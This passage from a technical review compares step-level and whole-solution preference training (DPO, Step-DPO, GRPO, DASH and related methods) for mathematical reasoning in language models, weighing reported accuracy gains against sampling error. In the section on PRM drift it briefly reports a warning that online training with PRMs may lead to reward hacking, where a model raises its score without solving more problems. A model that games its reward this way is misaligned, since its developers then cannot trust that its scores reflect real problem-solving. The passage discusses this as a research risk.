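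A practical alternative would be to send pairs with small score differences, where the PRM is uncertain, to a stronger judge. Only these pairs would cost more to judge.

### When the model outgrows its PRM

A PRM that starts out accurate may become less so as the language model improves. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of SPPD, which uses the same PRM throughout.

First, the trained model may write solutions unlike those the PRM learned from. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues report that many perform worse when problems come from another field, are harder, or have solutions in another format. Second, scores that estimate value can become outdated even if the text doesn't change. For example, if the original model succeeded 30% of the time after a clumsy step and the trained model succeeds 70% of the time, the original score of 0.3 is now far too low.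 A PRM that scores correctness does not have this second problem.

Offline training limits the harm from errors in the PRM's scores. Within one round of DPO, the PRM scores only text that the model wrote before the round began, so training can't reward new text that the PRM overrates. Online reinforcement learning can, and Liu and colleagues warn that using PRMs there may lead to severe reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its score without solving more problems.

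For DPO, drift should appear between rounds. SPPD's second round used the same PRM and still gained 1.2 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on GSM8K. These gains amount to 6 or 7 problems on each test, so they show only that the PRM had not failed badly after one round.

### What step labels cost

Ordinary DPO needs several solutions per problem and a program to check their answers. The table shows what the step-level methods add.

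| Method | Source of step labels | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | GPT-4 or a person | Find the first error in each wrong solution, then sample new continuations |
| Step-KTO | A 70-billion-parameter model | Judge the steps of new solutions in every round |
| Full-Step-DPO | A PRM trained on final answers | Sample 32 solutions per problem and train the PRM |
| SPPD | An existing PRM | Sample 64 paths per problem and score every step |
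| GPO | Four completions per step | Generate the completions, then new solutions from the critical step |

Generating text usually takes the most computing time. Xu and colleagues needed about 8.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor to prepare their PRM's training data, because they copied each solution's final result to all its steps. Sampling eight completions from every step of a ten-step solution would require roughly 40 times as much text, since the average completion is about half a solution long, and would take about 340 hours at the same speed.

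A trained PRM takes comparatively little compute to use because it can score a solution in a single pass. Other researchers can also reuse it, as Yi and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues note that generative PRMs, which write a critique before giving a score, are slower. They also count the resources needed to maintain a PRM after deployment, which matters here because drift may force developers to retrain it.

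Claims about computing requirements depend on the comparison. Lin and colleagues criticise Step-DPO for using substantial computing resources, but their method also needs a very large judge. In online training, Yu and colleagues found that locating critical steps made PPO take about 1.9 times as long. Some of that extra time may be avoidable, because they could group several steps together in long solutions.

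Developers could instead use the same computing time for more whole solutions or another round of ordinary DPO. A fair test would give each method the same amount of computing time for generating and scoring text.

### Two baselines that disagree

Published results for ordinary DPO differ far more than those for the step-level methods. Lai and colleagues report that DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-SFT on MATH from 54.8% to 55.0%. Xu and colleagues started from the same model and report that its MATH accuracy fell from 53.9% to 20.0%, a drop of 33.9 points that their table lists as 23.9. They also report that its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.3% to 27.3%.

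Sampling error cannot explain this, since the fall on MATH is more than 35 standard errors, but the training settings might. If each DPO baseline used the settings of its paper's main method, those settings differed as follows.

| | Lai and colleagues' settings | Xu and colleagues' settings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5,000 | up to about 160,000 |
| Passes through the data | 8 | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 64 |
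| Updates | about 310 | up to about 2,500 |
| $\beta$ | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Log-ratio difference at which a pair's weight falls to 0.12 | 5 | 40 |

With the same peak learning rate, the second model would have had up to eight times as many updates, and its $\beta$ would have let each pair keep influencing training until the pair's log-ratio margin was eight times as large. Both differences allow more likelihood displacement.

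The choice of pairs could add to the problem. Xu and colleagues reused each solution in up to four pairs and chose the incorrect solutions with the lowest scores. The model may already be unlikely to write these solutions, and making them even less likely would teach it little while changing the probabilities of other text.

Uniform credit is a poor explanation for the collapse, because it was present in both experiments. It was also present when Xu and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT with DPO, which left MATH unchanged at 51.7% and raised GSM8K by 0.9 points. A model that loses 61 points on grade-school problems has probably stopped writing coherent solutions. Full-Step-DPO avoided the collapse, but it also divides each solution's push among its steps, so the step scores may not be what prevented it. A sweep over $\beta$ and the number of updates would show whether ordinary DPO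 could have avoided the collapse too.

The next table puts these results beside other comparisons of DPO with Step-DPO.

| Paper and starting model | Test set | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO: Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Step-DPO: Qwen2-72B-SFT | MATH | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Full-Step-DPO: Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO: Llama-3-8B-SFT | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
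| Full-Step-DPO: MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO: DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Step-KTO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 53.4 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Continuous-Utility DPO: DeepSeek-R1, 8B | DeepMath | 64.2 | 65.3 | 66.8 |

The DPO figure in the Step-KTO row includes the likelihood term on the preferred solution. The Step-DPO in the last row is a variant, because *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* took its labels from Math-Shepherd's PRM.

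Step-DPO beats DPO by 4 to 35 points in the three rows where DPO made the model worse, and all three leads are far larger than sampling error. In the other five rows, Step-DPO ranges from 1.6 points ahead to 1.4 points behind. Only the 1.6-point lead comes near two standard errors, and only if the two models' results are correlated. Step-DPO is therefore clearly better when DPO training goes wrong, but these results don't establish that it is better when DPO works.

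The Step-KTO row compares Step-DPO with whole-solution DPO plus a likelihood term, and it is especially useful because Lin and colleagues had no stake in either method. They trained Step-DPO themselves, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to locate the errors, and it solved seven fewer MATH500 problems than the whole-solution method. The standard error is 11 to 16 problems, so the difference is too small to show that either method is better. But the result suggests that the fair baseline for Step-DPO is DPO with a likelihood term, which none of the other rows includes.

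### Retesting Step-DPO

Xu and colleagues also retested two of the models Lai and colleagues released. All the MATH scores were about one point lower than in the original paper, but the gains were identical.

| Model | Original MATH scores | Retested MATH scores | Gain in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 to 55.8 | 53.9 to 54.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 52.9 to 54.1 | 51.7 to 52.9 | 1.2 |

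Comparing scores across the two papers would therefore hide almost all of the effect. The retest confirms that the released models differ as reported, but it can't show whether a new training run would give the same gain, because it used those same models.

New training runs were less consistent. When Xu and colleagues applied the public Step-DPO data to two other models, MATH accuracy rose by 0.7 points for one and fell by 0.8 for the other, while GSM8K accuracy rose by 1.9 and 1.6 points. Each change is around one standard error. This was a hard test for the method because the data did not contain these models' own mistakes. Lin and colleagues did use the model's own mistakes, and Step-DPO gained 3.4 points on MATH500, also little more than one standard error.

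The evidence on harder problems is mixed. Lai and colleagues report gains of 2.8 and 3.1 points for their two 72-billion-parameter models on Odyssey-MATH, a set of competition-level problems. Across the four smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested, Step-DPO lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points on Chinese entrance exam questions and by 0.9 points on university science problems. These drops are well within sampling error, since the sets have only 385 and 272 problems.

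### Online training with one reward per solution

Online reinforcement learning is another test of whether uniform credit is a serious obstacle. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), like whole-solution DPO, gives every token in a solution the same credit. This online method can take its rewards from an answer checker alone, and it has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, including that of DeepSeek-R1.

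Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, describe the method before proposing a change to it. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and every token of solution $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that six of eight solutions to $64^2 - 36^2$ are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right solution gets an advantage of $+0.58$ and each wrong one $-1.73$. GRPO therefore pushes down the sound steps in the wrong solutions too. But if all eight begin with the difference of squares formula, the total push on that step is

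$$6 \times 0.58 - 2 \times 1.73 \approx 0$$

if the solutions are equally long. A false product that appears in only one wrong solution gets the full $-1.73$. The credit is uniform within each solution, but across the group it falls mostly on the steps that separate right from wrong.

Whole-solution DPO can average out credit in the same way across many pairs. GRPO's advantage is that its samples are always recent. If an unlucky group lowers the probability of a sound step, the step will still tend to appear more often in later successes than in later failures, and training will raise its probability again. Training on a fixed set of DPO pairs can't make this correction. In their survey of mathematical reasoning, Wang and colleagues make the related point that DPO cannot explore beyond its preference data to discover new high-quality answers.

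The models that Lai and colleagues tested show how effective uniform online credit can be. DeepSeekMath-Instruct scored 46.8% on MATH, and further training with GRPO raised this to 51.7%, a gain of 4.9 points, or about five standard errors. Adding Step-DPO then raised accuracy by another 1.5 points, to 53.2%. Step-level pairs may therefore add something after online training, but the gain from uniform credit was about three times as large.

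Direct comparisons between online methods and DPO are scarce. When Yu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with DPO and with PPO, neither was clearly better. DPO scored higher on MATH500 (82.4% to 79.6%) and on three broader tests. PPO scored higher on GSM8K, by 0.9 points, and on two 30-problem competition sets, by one or two problems each. Most of these differences are within sampling error. PPO learns a value function that can give tokens different credit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving every token the same credit.

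### Finer credit in online training

A more direct test is to add step-level credit to GRPO and change nothing else. Lee and colleagues do almost this with DASH. Reasoning models often state an answer and then keep reasoning, so DASH splits a solution wherever the model states an answer. Text leading to a correct answer gets a positive advantage and text leading to a wrong one gets a negative advantage, so DASH needs no PRM. If a model reaches the correct answer, 2800, but keeps reasoning and ends with 1400, training rewards the work up to 2800 and penalises the rest.

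The table gives accuracies for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Dr. GRPO is a variant that removes biases related to solution length and problem difficulty.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
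| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH raised average accuracy by 0.5 and 1.3 points, but lowered accuracy in two of the eight individual comparisons. The largest gain, 4.1 points on MinervaMath, corresponds to 11 more problems solved. With two other models, the average gains over GRPO were 1.5 and 4.1 points.

An ablation raises doubts about the explanation. DASH also gives partial reward to a whole solution that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Without this partial reward, the average fell to 54.6%, below both ordinary GRPO and the untrained model. In that run at least, segment-level credit with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward did not help.

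Finer credit should matter more in long tasks where one action can decide the result. *StepOPSD* (Zhang, Lin and Wu, 2026) tested this with agents that do simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. An older copy of the model rescores each action after seeing a successful attempt at the same task, and the method adjusts credit for actions that this copy finds much more or less likely. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average success rose from 42.1% under GRPO to 56.3% with one setting, but only to 43.8% with another. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 70.0% and the new method reached between 69.5% and 83.6%. A rival method that adjusts credit for single tokens, without dividing the task into steps, reached 84.4%. Better credit may help agents a lot, but these results don't show that the step is the right unit.

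Training can also improve without finer credit within a solution. *MGE-PO* (Huang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) keeps one advantage per solution but adjusts its size. Correct solutions get a larger bonus when the model was more certain in writing them, and wrong solutions get a larger penalty when it was less certain. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems from 41.3% to 45.0%. The same rule added 3.4 and 3.2 points to two other online methods. These gains are larger than most of DASH's, though the models and tests differ. A gain over GRPO is therefore weak evidence that uniform credit within a solution was limiting GRPO's accuracy.

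Liu and colleagues conclude that using PRMs for the reward in online training has no clear advantage, and that rewards for final answers can work better. The quality of the PRM can also affect results. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using PRISM instead of the original PRM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5%, a difference of about six standard errors. On MATH500 the gain was only 1.6 points, and accuracy fell slightly on two other test sets.

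Uniform credit is therefore not a serious obstacle in itself, at least for mathematics problems with checkable answers and enough fresh samples. It may still do harm in DPO, where a few thousand fixed pairs may not average out the undeserved penalties on sound steps. So step-level training should be judged by whether it learns more from limited data, and the baseline to beat is repeated whole-solution training with a likelihood term and fresh samples in each round.
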